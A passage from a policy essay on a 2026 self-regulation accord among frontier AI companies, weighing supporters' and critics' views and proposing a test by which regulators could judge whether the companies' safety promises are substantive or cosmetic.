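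Stricter rules would probably bring established firms more work at higher prices, but anyone can confirm the gap they describe by reading the accord. A regulator should be more careful with the remedies these firms propose. Accreditation, which Desai recommends "where appropriate", could exclude small research groups that know a great deal about AI models but have never followed the audit profession's standards. METR, for example, is not an audit firm, but it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

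Desai accepts part of this point. She writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A regulator could require each audit team to include both, whatever firm they came from. Desai also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers, which is a reason to apply terms like those above only to companies with the most capable models.

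### What supporters and critics say

Supporters mostly defend the accord as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions unanswered. The signers accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

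A genuine first step should come with a date for the second. The accord did poorly on this in September, when it had no dates, but better nine weeks later, once the companies had agreed on five. The most important steps, the first audit report and any move towards legislation, still have no date. Supporters would have a much stronger case if the companies set one for the report.

Flexibility is another argument for the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Detailed rules have gone out of date quickly in AI, and a two-page text may last longer. But the accord lets the company choose both the result and the method, when a promise could fix the result and leave only the method open.

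Trump gave a different reason for leaving the work to the companies. He said it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have both investigated advanced models in detail, although outsiders need time and access to do this and few have the skills. The accord's third layer would also make little sense if outsiders couldn't investigate models.

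Critics doubt that the companies' interests match the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and expected hacking incidents to have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the risks. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

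Many Americans seem to share these doubts. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The poll doesn't measure opinion of the accord itself.

Pascal's claim that only law and liability can work is too strong. OpenAI's monitoring of its tests probably reduced the risk of another break-in before any court or legislature had acted. The critics are more persuasive on the accord's wording. The accord's supporters could answer them by publishing demanding standards in January, and would lose little if they already intended to follow such standards.

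The accord may also be the best that anyone could get from Washington in September 2026. Trump opposed legislation, and Congress was at an impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had made a House task force's earlier legislative proposals "obsolete". In that situation, the public may have lost nothing by getting a weak accord. A regulator should still call it weak, so that legislators don't treat it as a reason to stop working on a law.

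### Mistakes the test can make

The test could lead a regulator to reject promises that do some good. Suppose ten promises each reduce a risk by 3%, and the regulator ignores any reduction below 5%. It would reject all ten, although together they would reduce the risk by about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). To avoid this, the regulator should also test related promises as a package.

A package of safety commitments helps only if its parts work independently. The accord's four layers don't, because the team, the auditor and the board committee all check the same controls. If the controls are weak by design, all three can confirm that those controls work as intended without making anyone safer.

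The regulator also has to decide how much proof to demand. Suppose that accepting a cosmetic promise would delay a useful law and cause 50 units of harm, while rejecting a substantive one would lead to an unnecessary rule that causes 10. The regulator should then accept a promise only if it is at least 83% likely to be substantive (50/60). If the unnecessary rule would also cause 50 units of harm, even odds would be enough. People who read the accord's wording the same way may still disagree about the accord because they estimate these harms differently.

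A company can still do the work it promised if the regulator rejects the promise. The regulator can continue preparing a rule while encouraging the company to keep a small promise. But if the regulator treats every small promise with contempt, companies may stop making them.

Developers could also learn to pass the test without reducing the risk. A company might name a narrow harm on which it already does well, so the regulator should choose the harm. It might delay a safeguard until after signing so that the safeguard looked new, which would be worse than making no promise. Budgets and plans from before the negotiations would help expose such a delay. Large companies can afford lawyers to draft promises that fit the test, so a small developer with a better safeguard could get a lower mark.

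Officials can misuse the test too. The president signed the accord and called it "a form of protection", and his task force now discusses its implementation with the companies. Its members would find it awkward to conclude that the accord was cosmetic. People who had no part in the negotiations should apply the test, preferably two working separately. They would often disagree, as the researchers who scored the 2023 White House promises did, and this test's questions are harder.

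A regulator can find out whether the test works by recording which promises pass and which fail. A year later, it could hire the same outside evaluators to attack the safeguards developers adopted under both kinds of promise. If the safeguards adopted under passing promises were no harder to defeat, the test would be measuring how well companies write promises, and the regulator would need to change it.
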